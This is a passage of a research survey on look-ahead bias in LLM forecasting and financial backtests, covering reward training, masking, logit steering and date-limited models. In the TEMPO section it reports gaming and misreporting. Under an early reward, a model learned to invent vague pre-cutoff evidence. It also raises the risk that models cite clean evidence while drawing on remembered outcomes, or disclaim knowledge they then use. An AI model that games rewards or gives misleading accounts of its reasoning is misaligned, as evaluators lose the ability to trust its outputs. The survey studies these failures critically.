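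For each training question, the model writes 12 answers, each with a list of dated evidence, a paragraph of reasoning and a forecast. Another language model checks whether the dates are plausible and corrects those that are not. If even one of the 12 answers contains a claim from after the as-of date, accuracy earns no reward for the whole group. Each answer instead receives a reward based mainly on its number of leaked claims, n:

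reward = e^(−0.5n)

A clean answer gets 1, an answer with one leak gets 0.61 and an answer with two gets 0.37. Training makes the higher-scoring answers in the group of 12 more likely. When all 12 are clean, the reward is a score for the forecast's accuracy, multiplied by factors for citing the listed evidence, giving enough of it and reasoning at sufficient length. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing a leak, all 12 will be clean only 54% of the time, so even rare leaks often block the reward for accuracy.

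Zhang and Stadie chose this all-or-nothing rule because, under a combined reward, better forecasts could make up for a few leaks. The table compares the approaches on the newer of their two models, Qwen3.5-35B. Each cell gives the score (higher is better), then the share of claims that leaked.

| Task | Instruction only | TimeSPEC | TEMPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking shares | 0.690; 12.7% | 0.590; 1.5% | 0.630; 2.4% |
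| Basketball salaries | 0.558; 11.9% | 0.656; 0.7% | 0.631; 1.7% |
| Court rulings | 0.675; 2.1% | 0.811; 0.8% | 0.741; 0.6% |

TEMPO did 0.060 worse on shares than the instruction alone but better on the other two tasks. The older model, Qwen3-30B, improved on all three. These gains do not show that a model can strictly ignore later events without performing worse, because TEMPO had been trained on about 900 to 1,200 similar questions per task. TimeSPEC had the advantage of web search.

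### Clean reasons and remembered answers

TimeSPEC and TEMPO both evaluate what a model writes. A model could use a memorized outcome to shape its forecast, then cite older evidence in support. Li and colleagues found clean explanations alongside better scores on older questions, which is consistent with this possibility. DeepSeek's plausible answers about November 2008 are also consistent with it.

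The Shapley calculation would miss such a case because it divides up only the improvement that the claims bring over a forecast made without them. If the model already remembers the outcome, the memory has improved that starting forecast, and the calculation attributes none of the benefit to any claim. A rationale made only of clean claims has a leakage rate of zero, whatever the model remembers. When the models could not search, Zhang and colleagues found leakage rates of at most 0.6% on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. This shows that the method raises few false alarms, but not that it catches hidden memory.

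TimeSPEC's last step limits the material in the prompt, but the model still remembers later events, and only another instruction tells it to use nothing except the approved evidence. In one test, the model ranked five healthcare shares as of 1 December 2019. TimeSPEC removed every reference to the pandemic, but the model still ranked the vaccine maker Moderna first, citing the company's recovery during 2019. An analyst might have reached that view at the time, but a model could also have chosen Moderna because it remembered the pandemic and then cited the recovery instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC leaves later information in the model's memory, "blocked" rather than "removed", but this example raises doubts about whether the information is blocked.

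TEMPO could make the problem worse. Once all the answers appear free of later information, it rewards accuracy on questions whose outcomes may well be in the model's training data. A model could earn that reward by using the remembered outcome and citing only older evidence. With an early version of the reward, the model learned within 50 training steps to invent vague evidence with dates before the cutoff.

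The final version rewards fuller evidence, but its checker still examines only dates, not whether the evidence is true. In one example, the output of the model given only an instruction included a 14% fall in Occidental Petroleum's revenue for the third quarter of 2019, while the TEMPO-trained model's output included a 10% rise. The checker accepted both figures, though at least one is wrong.

Zhang and Stadie compare TEMPO's scores on older questions with scores on questions from after February 2026, whose outcomes neither model could have known. TEMPO's scores were 14% to 45% higher, which they take as confirmation of genuine forecasting. But memory would also raise scores on older questions. The scores on the later questions also come from the models before TEMPO training, so they do not measure how well the trained models forecast without memory.

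The share-ranking result is particularly hard to interpret. The trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630 for December 2019 to June 2020, while random rankings would average 0.5. Some of that margin could be skill, such as recognising which companies were financially weak, but nobody at the start of the period could have foreseen the pandemic that drove the market.

A more direct test would apply TimeSPEC and TEMPO to twin models like those in the planted-outcome experiment, where only one copy had read the outcomes. If either method prevents memory from affecting forecasts, that copy should lose its advantage over the other.

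## Hiding names and dates, and suppressing recall at the output

Masking removes or replaces the names, dates and figures in a document that could help a model recall what happened next, so that the model has to judge the text by its remaining content. Other methods leave the document unchanged and adjust the model's output probabilities. Either approach can lower a backtest's score, and it is then hard to tell whether the score fell because the model recalled less or because it lost skill.

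### One news item in three forms

Suppose a model reads an invented news item about a cruise line, dated a few weeks before the pandemic halted cruises, and has to predict whether the share price will rise.

| Version | Text | What a model could still infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Harlow Cruises of Miami said on 3 February 2020 that it had ordered new ships for $1.8 billion. | The company, the period and the collapse in travel that followed |
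| Anonymised | Company A of Place A said on Date A that it had ordered new ships for Amount A. | A shipping or cruise company is expanding; perhaps its identity, if few companies ordered ships |
| Entity-swapped | The company, of Oslo, said on 3 February 2020 that it had ordered new ships for $600 million. | The period, and so the pandemic; the place and price point to a different company |

The anonymised version hides the company's size as well as its identity. An order for $1.8 billion might be routine for a large cruise line and reckless for a small one, and the text no longer shows which kind of company placed it. The swapped version reads naturally and still contains a price, though a false one.

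### Lookahead and distraction

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, were the first to measure how masking affects a trading backtest. They asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. A simulated portfolio then bought companies with good news and bet against those with bad news, for one trading period at a time. One set had 129,431 headlines from the web about 6,723 companies, and the other had 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about 678 large companies.

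For the masked version, the researchers replaced each company's name with "Blahblahblah". They also replaced the names of its best-known products, such as Microsoft's Xbox, because a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it.

Before the cutoff, trades based on the masked headlines earned more than trades based on the originals, even though memory of later share prices should have helped with the originals. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), ignoring trading costs.

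| Period | Headlines | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2015 – September 2021 | Web | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| January 2015 – September 2021 | Thomson Reuters | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | Web | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | Thomson Reuters | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Glasserman and Lin explained this by separating two effects of a company's name. Lookahead, in their narrow sense, is specific knowledge of what happened immediately after the news, and it can only raise returns. Distraction is everything else the model knows about the company that affects how it reads the headline, and it can raise or lower returns. Since the original headlines did worse overall, distraction must have lowered returns by more than lookahead raised them.

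One headline reported that Pfizer would buy its rival Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan when it saw the name and good when it didn't. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period, so the model's answer without the name was right. The model may have learned in training that the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%.

If it had, this was temporal contamination too, because the collapse came after the date of the headline. Some of what Glasserman and Lin call distraction is therefore later information that distorts a one-day forecast. Their result shows that later information did not raise returns on balance, but GPT-3.5 may still have used it.

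The name also led the model to give positive or negative answers when neutral ones would have done better. On web headlines from before the cutoff, the original version lost an average of 242 basis points when its answer was wrong and the masked answer was neutral, compared with 97 for the masked version in the reverse case. Distraction can also occur after the cutoff, since a model may be biased about a famous company even without information about its future. The Thomson Reuters headlines, all about large companies, show some sign of this in the later period, but the difference is not quite significant.

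### Checking the disguise

Removing names often leaves enough clues to identify a company, as Sarkar and Vafa found with earnings calls. One of Glasserman and Lin's masked headlines about Microsoft still mentioned *Halo Infinite*, a game Microsoft publishes.

In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) removed the names of the chipmaker AMD and its executives from an earnings call. The text still mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. None of these details is unique to AMD, but many language models can identify the company from the combination of them.

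Their method breaks up such combinations by exchanging details between companies. It divides the calls into short passages, groups passages with similar meanings, and swaps places, organisations or other details between passages from different calls. The more details it swaps, the harder the company is to identify and the more the text departs from the original. Greve and Sablica choose how much to swap by weighing an estimate of how many revealing combinations remain against a measure of how unusual the altered passages have become.

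They tried this on 35 earnings calls by information companies from the first quarter of 2018, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the companies. Both models did significantly worse than on the original text. But the researchers left the dates unchanged, so a model could still recall what happened to the industry or the economy after early 2018. The method also assumes that a model can recognize a company only from combinations of named details, and not from an executive's style of speaking.

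Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) developed a more thorough method, which they call entity neutering. A language model masks the identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a separate model can no longer recognise the company. According to an abstract published by the University of Chile, ChatGPT and other models did no better than chance at identifying the companies in over 500,000 neutered news articles. When the company could not be identified, the original and neutered versions received the same sentiment rating more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

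*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of this procedure with simple tagging, in which software replaces each name, date or number with a numbered placeholder. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of tagged earnings calls, but in only 9% of neutered ones. Neutering reduced identification to chance for news articles but not for earnings calls, possibly because the calls are long, averaging about 9,500 tokens.

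Wu and colleagues counted a date as identified only if the model's guess fell within seven days of it, a demanding standard that was met for 6% of tagged calls and 3% of neutered ones. A model that guessed "spring 2020" could be off by a month and still use training data about the pandemic. A model might also use knowledge that it cannot state when asked, as GPT-5 did when it disclaimed knowledge of facts and then chose the right answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models often reconstruct names and dates from the surrounding context.

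### Evidence that disappears with the names

Masking can also remove information that an honest forecaster would need. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. The layoffs may signal deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but disciplined cost control at a profitable technology company, and tagging can turn both announcements into the same sentence.

To measure this loss without interference from memory, they used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff. The model read each call in its original, tagged and neutered forms and estimated the chance that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year.

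Estimates from the original text predicted downgrades best. A one-standard-deviation increase in the estimate was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher rate of actual downgrades, compared with 4.7 points for tagged text and 4.9 for neutered text. When Wu and colleagues put the original and masked estimates into one regression, the masked estimate added no detectable information. The model could not have learned these outcomes in training, so memory probably does not explain the original text's advantage.

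Numbers and the names of people and organisations mattered most. Restoring either kind of detail to the tagged text raised the figure from 4.7 to 5.8 points, while restoring only places raised it to 4.9. The researchers also had the model rate ten aspects of credit risk and quote a passage to support each rating. After masking, it often quoted different passages. Even when it quoted the same passage, it rated the risk differently, usually higher. Differences in how the model interpreted the same passages accounted for about three-fifths of the lost predictive power, and differences in which passages it chose accounted for the rest.

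GPT-4o and o3-mini showed the same general pattern. So did forecasts of share-price reactions to earnings calls, although the loss there was small. A one-standard-deviation rise in sentiment was associated with a return of 2.49 percentage points without masking and 2.33 with it. The loss was also modest on short news headlines, whereas in Glasserman and Lin's results masking sometimes raised returns. Names may have distracted GPT-3.5 more than the newer models, but the studies also used different headlines and periods.

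Wu and colleagues propose a measure of how much masking changed the reading of an individual document, called the anonymization gap:

Gap = |A/ρ − R|

R is the model's score for the original document and A is its score for the masked one, each rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The correlation between the two across all documents is ρ. Dividing by ρ adjusts for the general weakening of the signal, so the gap reflects what is specific to one document.

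In the downgrade test, ρ was about 0.9. For a call with an original score of 1, a masked score of 0.9 would give a gap of |0.9/0.9 − 1| = 0, and a masked score of 0.45 would give a gap of 0.5. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well for documents with larger gaps. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap weakened the relationship by about 37% for tagged text and 24% for neutered text.

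The gap is easy to use because a tester can calculate it without knowing any outcomes. But the formula assumes that memory of later events affects neither score. In a contaminated backtest, a large gap could also occur because masking removed an outcome the model remembered. A tester can therefore use the gap to choose documents for inspection, but not to determine what masking removed from them.

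### Contamination removed or evidence destroyed

A drop in score after masking is therefore ambiguous. Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between original and masked text as an upper limit on lookahead bias, but Wu and colleagues show that a difference can arise without that bias. The difference could also understate the bias if masking removes distractions, because the resulting improvement in score could hide the effect of lost recall.

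Comparing the effect of masking before and after the cutoff can help. After the cutoff, masking cannot remove remembered outcomes, so any change comes from lost evidence or reduced distraction. For a score where higher is better, the estimated gain from memory is

(original − masked, before the cutoff) − (original − masked, after the cutoff)

If masking reduces accuracy by five percentage points before the cutoff and by two after it, the estimated contribution of recall is three points. This estimate is valid only if masking removes the same amount of legitimate information in both periods. That is doubtful, because a company's name may give the model more current background knowledge for a document from before the cutoff. The estimate also excludes any recall that still occurs after masking.

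For Glasserman and Lin's returns, the formula gives +3.1 basis points a day with Thomson Reuters headlines and −11.1 with web headlines. Judging by the published test statistics, the first figure is smaller than its standard error and the second is about twice its own in size. Neither suggests that memory raised returns much, and the second is more consistent with later knowledge having made the model's judgments worse.

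Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison using calls from the year before the cutoff. Neither the original nor the masked scores predicted downgrades better in that year, even when the researchers shortened the forecast from twelve months to three so that more of the outcomes fell before the cutoff. This suggests that memory played little part in the downgrade test. The result is weaker evidence about other tests, because training text covers the last months before a cutoff thinly and few downgrades attract as much coverage as a market crash. When the researchers repeated the comparison with share-price reactions, sentiment from all three versions predicted returns significantly less well before the cutoff. They concluded that the relationship between sentiment and returns had probably changed, and set the result aside.

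Twin models, one contaminated and one not, would give a clearer answer because both would read the same documents. If masking lowered the uncontaminated copy's accuracy, that drop would be due to lost evidence. Any further drop in the contaminated copy would be accuracy it had gained from memory.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

The alternative is to show the model the original document and suppress its recall as it writes. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adjusting the scores can change the answer without altering the model's weights.

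Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two small helper models. They train one on the information that the large model should forget and the other on information it should retain. The difference between the helpers' scores then corrects the large model:

new score = large + α × (retain − forget)

The correction multiplies the large model's probability for each token by (retain ÷ forget)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The setting α controls the strength of the correction.

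Suppose a tester asks which of two companies Microsoft might buy, and the large model gives 80% to the company Microsoft did buy and 20% to the other. The forget model gives them 60% and 40%, and the retain model gives them 20% and 80%. With α = 1, the new values are 0.8 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.27 and 0.2 × 0.8/0.4 = 0.40. After rescaling to sum to 100%, the probability of the company Microsoft bought has fallen from 80% to 40%.

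A second version compares the helpers' scores and bans the k tokens whose forget score exceeds the retain score by the most, setting the score of each to minus infinity.

Merchant and Levy tested both versions on corporate mergers, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and two 4-billion-parameter helper models. They chose 41 large deals that the big model remembered and the small one mostly did not, and trained the forget model on some of them. They then asked the big model which companies the buyer might consider as of the end of the year before each deal. Both versions significantly reduced how often it named the real target. The big model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the first version and to 75.1% with the second.

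The test shows that the method can suppress chosen facts. A backtest is harder because the tester rarely knows in advance which facts would help, and would need to train the forget model on a broad sample of everything after the as-of date. Some of those mergers may have been sensible guesses at the time, so a good correction should reduce their probability without ruling them out. The method is also sensitive to format. If one helper assigns high probability to a company's name after "1." and the other to a ticker symbol, the difference between their scores can reflect layout instead of knowledge.

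### FinCAD

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, avoid the helpers by running one model on two prompts. Their method, FinCAD, adapts an earlier technique for making a model rely on a supplied document instead of its own mistaken beliefs. The context prompt contains the stock, the date and the financial data available at the time. The memory prompt omits the data and uses an instruction meant to bring out whatever the model remembers. The scores combine as

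new score = (1 + α) × context − α × memory

If the context prompt gives "buy" a 70% chance and "sell" 30%, and the memory prompt gives them 90% and 10%, then with α = 1 the chance of "buy" falls to 38%.

This correction may not cancel memory exactly. Suppose the data add h to the score for "buy" and memory adds m. The context prompt gives h + m, and a memory prompt that brings out the same memory gives m. The new score is then (1 + α)(h + m) − αm, or (1 + α)h + m. The data's contribution has grown, but memory still adds m. To cancel memory at α = 1, the memory prompt would have to bring it out twice as strongly as the context prompt does. If the memory prompt brought it out more strongly than that, the correction would push the model away from the outcome it remembers.

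FinCAD therefore searches automatically for an instruction that maximises recall of past share-price movements. For three of the five main models, the search returned its starting instruction, which asks the model to recall its training data. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it returned a prompt about a corporation's resilience in a volatile economy. It is less clear that subtracting the response to that prompt removes memory in particular.

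The correction strength α also varies by stock and date. FinCAD has the model complete a sentence such as "After 1 March 2015, Nvidia stock went" and measures its confidence in "up" or "down". The correction is strong only when the model is more confident than usual for that stock and its confidence varies between dates. Equal confidence at every date may only reflect a general bias in the company's favor, which FinCAD tries not to change.

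Li, Wang and Ma tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five heavily covered stocks: Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. Each model traded one stock at a time from 2010 to 2020, starting with $100,000, and could not bet on a fall in price. The correction lowered the final value of the portfolio most for Starling-7B, by an average of 67.1%. The average fall was 45.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19.1% for Phi-4, but Llama-3.1-8B ended 26.5% higher, mainly because of a large gain on Apple.

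A fall in returns is weak evidence that FinCAD removed memory. All five stocks rose enormously, so anything that made a model hold fewer shares would have reduced its profit. Trading Nvidia, Qwen turned $100,000 into $1.09 million without FinCAD and $237,000 with it, while buying and holding would have produced $1.38 million. Without FinCAD, Qwen did worse than buying and holding on all five stocks, so there is little sign that it was profiting from hindsight in the first place.

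The correction is also not always strongest where models are likely to remember more. In four of the five models, it was strongest in the early years and weakened later, although Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models recalled share prices better for recent periods. The correction was stronger on average for six smaller companies than for the five famous ones, both in Llama (0.65 against 0.35) and in Starling (0.92 against 0.82).

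The out-of-sample check used 2025, after every model's reported cutoff, when a good correction should have nothing to remove. For Phi-4, α was zero on every trading day, so its trades did not change. Qwen's results changed on two stocks, by $8,000 and $2,000. Returns for the three larger models stayed within $8,000 of the uncorrected results. Returns for the two smaller models changed more, and Starling ended with less money than it did without the correction on four of the five stocks. FinCAD was therefore mostly inactive for the larger models after the cutoff. The check is not fully independent, because the researchers used the models' confidence on dates after the cutoff to set the scale of the correction.

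They also ranked 11 models by the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) each achieved when trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500. If contamination distorts the ranking for 2010–2020, removing it should bring that ranking closer to the one for 2025. The average rank correlation between the two periods rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD, but fell to 0.55 with anonymisation and 0.48 with a stricter instruction to ignore the future. The anonymised prompts still showed the date and the price history, so this was a weak form of masking. The comparison also depends on one fund, one later year and one run per model.

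For four of the models, FinCAD changed average accuracy on five general tests only slightly, by between −1.7 and +2.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-7B's average fell by 4.3 points, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by 21.3, so subtracting the memory prompt can also damage ordinary reasoning.

### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the tested model | Other requirements |
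| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymisation or entity swapping | Text in and text out | Software to find names and other details |
| Entity neutering | Text in and text out | A model to rewrite the text and another to test the disguise |
| Merchant and Levy's method | Scores for every possible next token | Two small models with the same tokens, trained for the task |
| FinCAD | Scores for every possible next token | A second run of the model for each token and a search for a memory prompt |

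Both output methods leave the tested model's weights unchanged, but they have to intervene each time the model chooses a token. In practice, this limits them to models that testers can run themselves. Li, Wang and Ma suggest that a simpler version could work with a service that reveals probabilities for "buy", "sell" and "hold", and that repeated sampling might work with one that returns only text. They did not test either option, or any model above 14 billion parameters. Masking is usually the only one of these methods available for leading commercial models.

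## Models trained only on text from before a fixed date

A date-limited model never trains on later text, whereas instructions, masking and output corrections all leave later events in the model's weights. But researchers have to train a new model for each as-of date and keep later text out of a collection of billions of words. These models have been small so far.

### Dating the training text

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages that records when a crawler copied each page. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot report the events of 2016, so the crawl date is a safe cutoff. They trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, which took roughly 2,000 GPU hours.

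Older text has no crawl date, so builders rely on library catalogues and scanned pages. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 to train TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Nearly 98% of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. They deleted library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from the training text. They also built the model's tokenizer, its list of word fragments, from the old text alone, because a standard tokenizer would include modern vocabulary.

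The largest model of this kind with published details is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that talkie's developers used conventional text-recognition software because AI models that read page images can insert modern facts into old text. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription partly explains talkie's low scores on some tests.

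### Teaching a model to answer questions

A model trained only on text from before a fixed date can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually fix this by training it further on example questions and answers, but people or models with present-day knowledge wrote most of the available examples.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models with annual cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. To keep later knowledge out of the instruction-tuning data, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to screen public collections of conversations for anything that appeared or became important after 1999. They kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 classified with full confidence as free of such material, and tuned every model on the same set of about 425,000.

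Luo and colleagues argue that such filtering is not enough, because a modern model's answers reflect modern usage even when they contain no facts from after the cutoff. Their method and Yan and colleagues' restrict the vocabulary instead. Each answer can use only words from a source passage that predates the cutoff, plus common function words such as "the" and "and", and a program rejects any answer that breaks this rule.

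The rule keeps out new names but still allows new combinations of old words. For example, an October 2016 article that named both US presidential candidates and said that one of them "won" a primary would contain every word needed to state the result of the November election. Yan and colleagues used a modern model to write the questions and answers, so this kind of leak is possible, though they report no example of one.

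### Leaks that got through

Several of these models were trained on some text from after their cutoff dates. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". That leak is harmless in a forecasting test, but others are not. When Levine and colleagues asked the model talkie who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. They attribute this to imperfect filtering, although they also call such models "contamination-free by construction".

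The contamination seems patchy. When asked about the world of 2026, talkie described steamships connecting London and New York in ten days, as The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*. A model trained on much post-war text would be unlikely to give that answer.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, where the recorded date for a volume of a journal or other series can be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter. An early version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The probable source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

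To see how common such leaks were, they asked several models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts answers that gave the correct year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The higher figure counts all answers with such a detail, with or without the correct year.

| Model | Cutoff | Recall of events before the cutoff | Recall of events after the cutoff |
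| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie, before instruction tuning | 1930 | 2.9–8.8% | 0.0–0.3% |
| talkie, after instruction tuning | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, after instruction tuning on the larger set | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |

The low figures after the cutoff are fairly reassuring for the tuned version of talkie, which recalled many earlier events. They are less reassuring for TypewriterLM, which by the stricter standard recalled only about one in sixteen of the events its training text should have covered, so the test would probably miss most leaked events too. The two rows for talkie also show that a model can hold a good deal of knowledge that a recall test detects only after instruction tuning.

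He et al. tested the ChronoGPT models for leakage by giving each one a list of three US presidents and asking for the next. No model named a president elected after its cutoff, but this is weak evidence against leakage, because every model with a cutoff of 2015 or later also failed to name Barack Obama as the president elected in 2008. A second test, on major events such as the SARS outbreak, is more convincing. The models correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about events up to their cutoffs, and none of 76 about later events.

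Yan and colleagues checked DatedGPT by measuring perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on company news headlines from each quarter. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity stopped falling around 2020 and then rose steadily, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that the models trained on little text from after their cutoffs, but an average over many headlines would not reveal a few later documents in the training data.

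### Old meanings and new ones

A model can also misread a text because its training data reaches too far back. Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, call this lookback bias. Their example is "running a program", which in the early 1900s meant organising an event and by the end of the century meant executing computer code. A model trained on text from both periods may blend the two meanings.

NoLBERT, a model with 109 million parameters, was trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. It turns text into numbers for statistical analysis and is not a chatbot. On four of five standard language tests, it outscored StoriesLM, an earlier family of similarly sized models that Suproteem Sarkar trained on historical newspapers with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963.

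To test whether NoLBERT reflected the period of its training text, Kakhbod and Li chose 20 words that had since gained new meanings and hid each word in two sentences. For "token", one sentence concerned a token of gratitude and the other a cryptocurrency. On average, NoLBERT gave the hidden word about 16 times as high a probability in the sentence with the older meaning. For another 20 words, the probability was about 13 times as high for the meanings of 1976–1995 as for those of the 19th century.

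These results are consistent with the intended date range, but the test did not include a modern model for comparison. "Token of gratitude" is still a common phrase, so a model trained last year might also predict that sentence more easily. The test also covers only word meanings, so it would not detect a memorized share price.

### How much later text adds to a backtest

Yan and colleagues used their annual models to measure lookahead bias. The models rated 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The clean version used the model with the previous year's cutoff for each year's headlines, while the contaminated version used the 2024 model for all of them.

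For the instruction-tuned models, a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 with the clean ratings and 3.65 with the contaminated ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher for the clean ratings and 33.0 basis points higher for the contaminated ones.

To isolate the effect of later text, the researchers put both ratings into one regression:

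return = β₁ × clean + β₂ × (contaminated − clean) + company and date effects + error

The bracketed term is the difference between the two ratings. If β₂ is positive, the contaminated rating predicts returns even among headlines that the clean model rated the same. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference predicted a return 26.4 basis points higher, a highly significant effect that Yan and colleagues call the lookahead premium.

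But β₂ can be positive without lookahead. Two analysts who read the same headline make different mistakes, so the second opinion usually adds some information even if neither knows the future. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that the clean model would earn a "premium" of about 13 basis points over the contaminated one if the roles were reversed, which hindsight cannot explain.

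The direct differences, 4.7 basis points and 0.45 in the Sharpe ratio, are therefore better measures of how much the backtest improved. They may still partly reflect how recent the training text is, because the clean model's text ends up to a year before the headline it rates.

ChronoGPT showed no significant premium in the same test, but its ratings also predicted returns poorly. In their own trading test, He and colleagues found that the newest ChronoGPT model did not do best in every period, and concluded that lookahead bias was modest. A weak model may be unable to make much use of what it has memorized, so this result does not show that a stronger model's bias would also be modest.

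### Models of the distant past

Historical models allow tests over much longer periods. Most of the published ones use English, though *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one in classical Chinese.

Levine and colleagues measured how well the model talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They used bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Worse predictions require more bits. Bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

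They present this as an early attempt to study how well a model anticipates the future. Changes in vocabulary could produce much the same curve, since a sentence about a satellite launch contains words that were rare or had other meanings in 1930. Luo and colleagues found similar rises near the cutoffs of several historical models, while surprise stayed roughly flat for the modern model Llama-3.1-8B. That comparison links the rise to the cutoff but does not separate the effect of unfamiliar events from that of unfamiliar words.

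Another experiment tested whether models could learn something invented after their training text ended. Levine and colleagues gave Python programming problems to pairs of models with the same design, one trained on pre-1931 text and the other on the modern web. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie turned a program that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A modern model might have memorised that solution, but talkie could have done so only if later text had leaked into its training data.

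Training on period text also affects style. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. They estimated that training it cost $1,440. They had GPT-1914 and GPT-4o continue passages from books of 1905–1914, then used another model to estimate the date of each continuation from its style.

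The researchers compared these estimates with those for genuine passages, using a measure that is zero when two distributions match. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when the prompt gave the date and one passage, and 0.350 with 20 passages, so more examples did not help. Further training on about 2,000 period passages reduced the score of the smaller GPT-4o-mini to 0.002.

Special training did not fully remove anachronism from GPT-4o-mini's answers. In a separate experiment, experts saw four answers to a question and tried to pick the one from a real period source. They chose the genuine text 56% of the time and the specially trained model's answer 30% of the time. The comparison did not include GPT-1914, whose continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's.

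### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis said, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

Nobody appears to have run this test with a 1911 cutoff. TypewriterLM's cutoff is close, but Luo and colleagues did not test it on relativity. The nearest attempt used Machina Mirabilis, a model independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* report. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested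 that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

Hla also supplied the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general relativity. This hint was later information, because Einstein devised the argument after 1900, and a tester would need hindsight to choose it over the many ideas that led nowhere. A strict test would have to control the prompts as carefully as the training text. It would also need a cleaner collection than TypewriterLM's, since one misdated physics journal could contain the answer.

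Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can deduce results from given axioms but lack a way to reach new axioms like Einstein's. The argument is theoretical, and Hla's failures do little to confirm it because they could reflect the weakness of one model. Zhang Jiaxin's article also reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

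### What a small model can stand in for

The main objection to date-limited models is that they are too weak to represent the models people want to test. ChronoGPT's base models were trained on about 70 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 trillion for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a modern model of similar size. An automatic judge rated ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers above Qwen's only 13% to 17% of the time. An uncontaminated score for ChronoGPT is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-5.5 can forecast.

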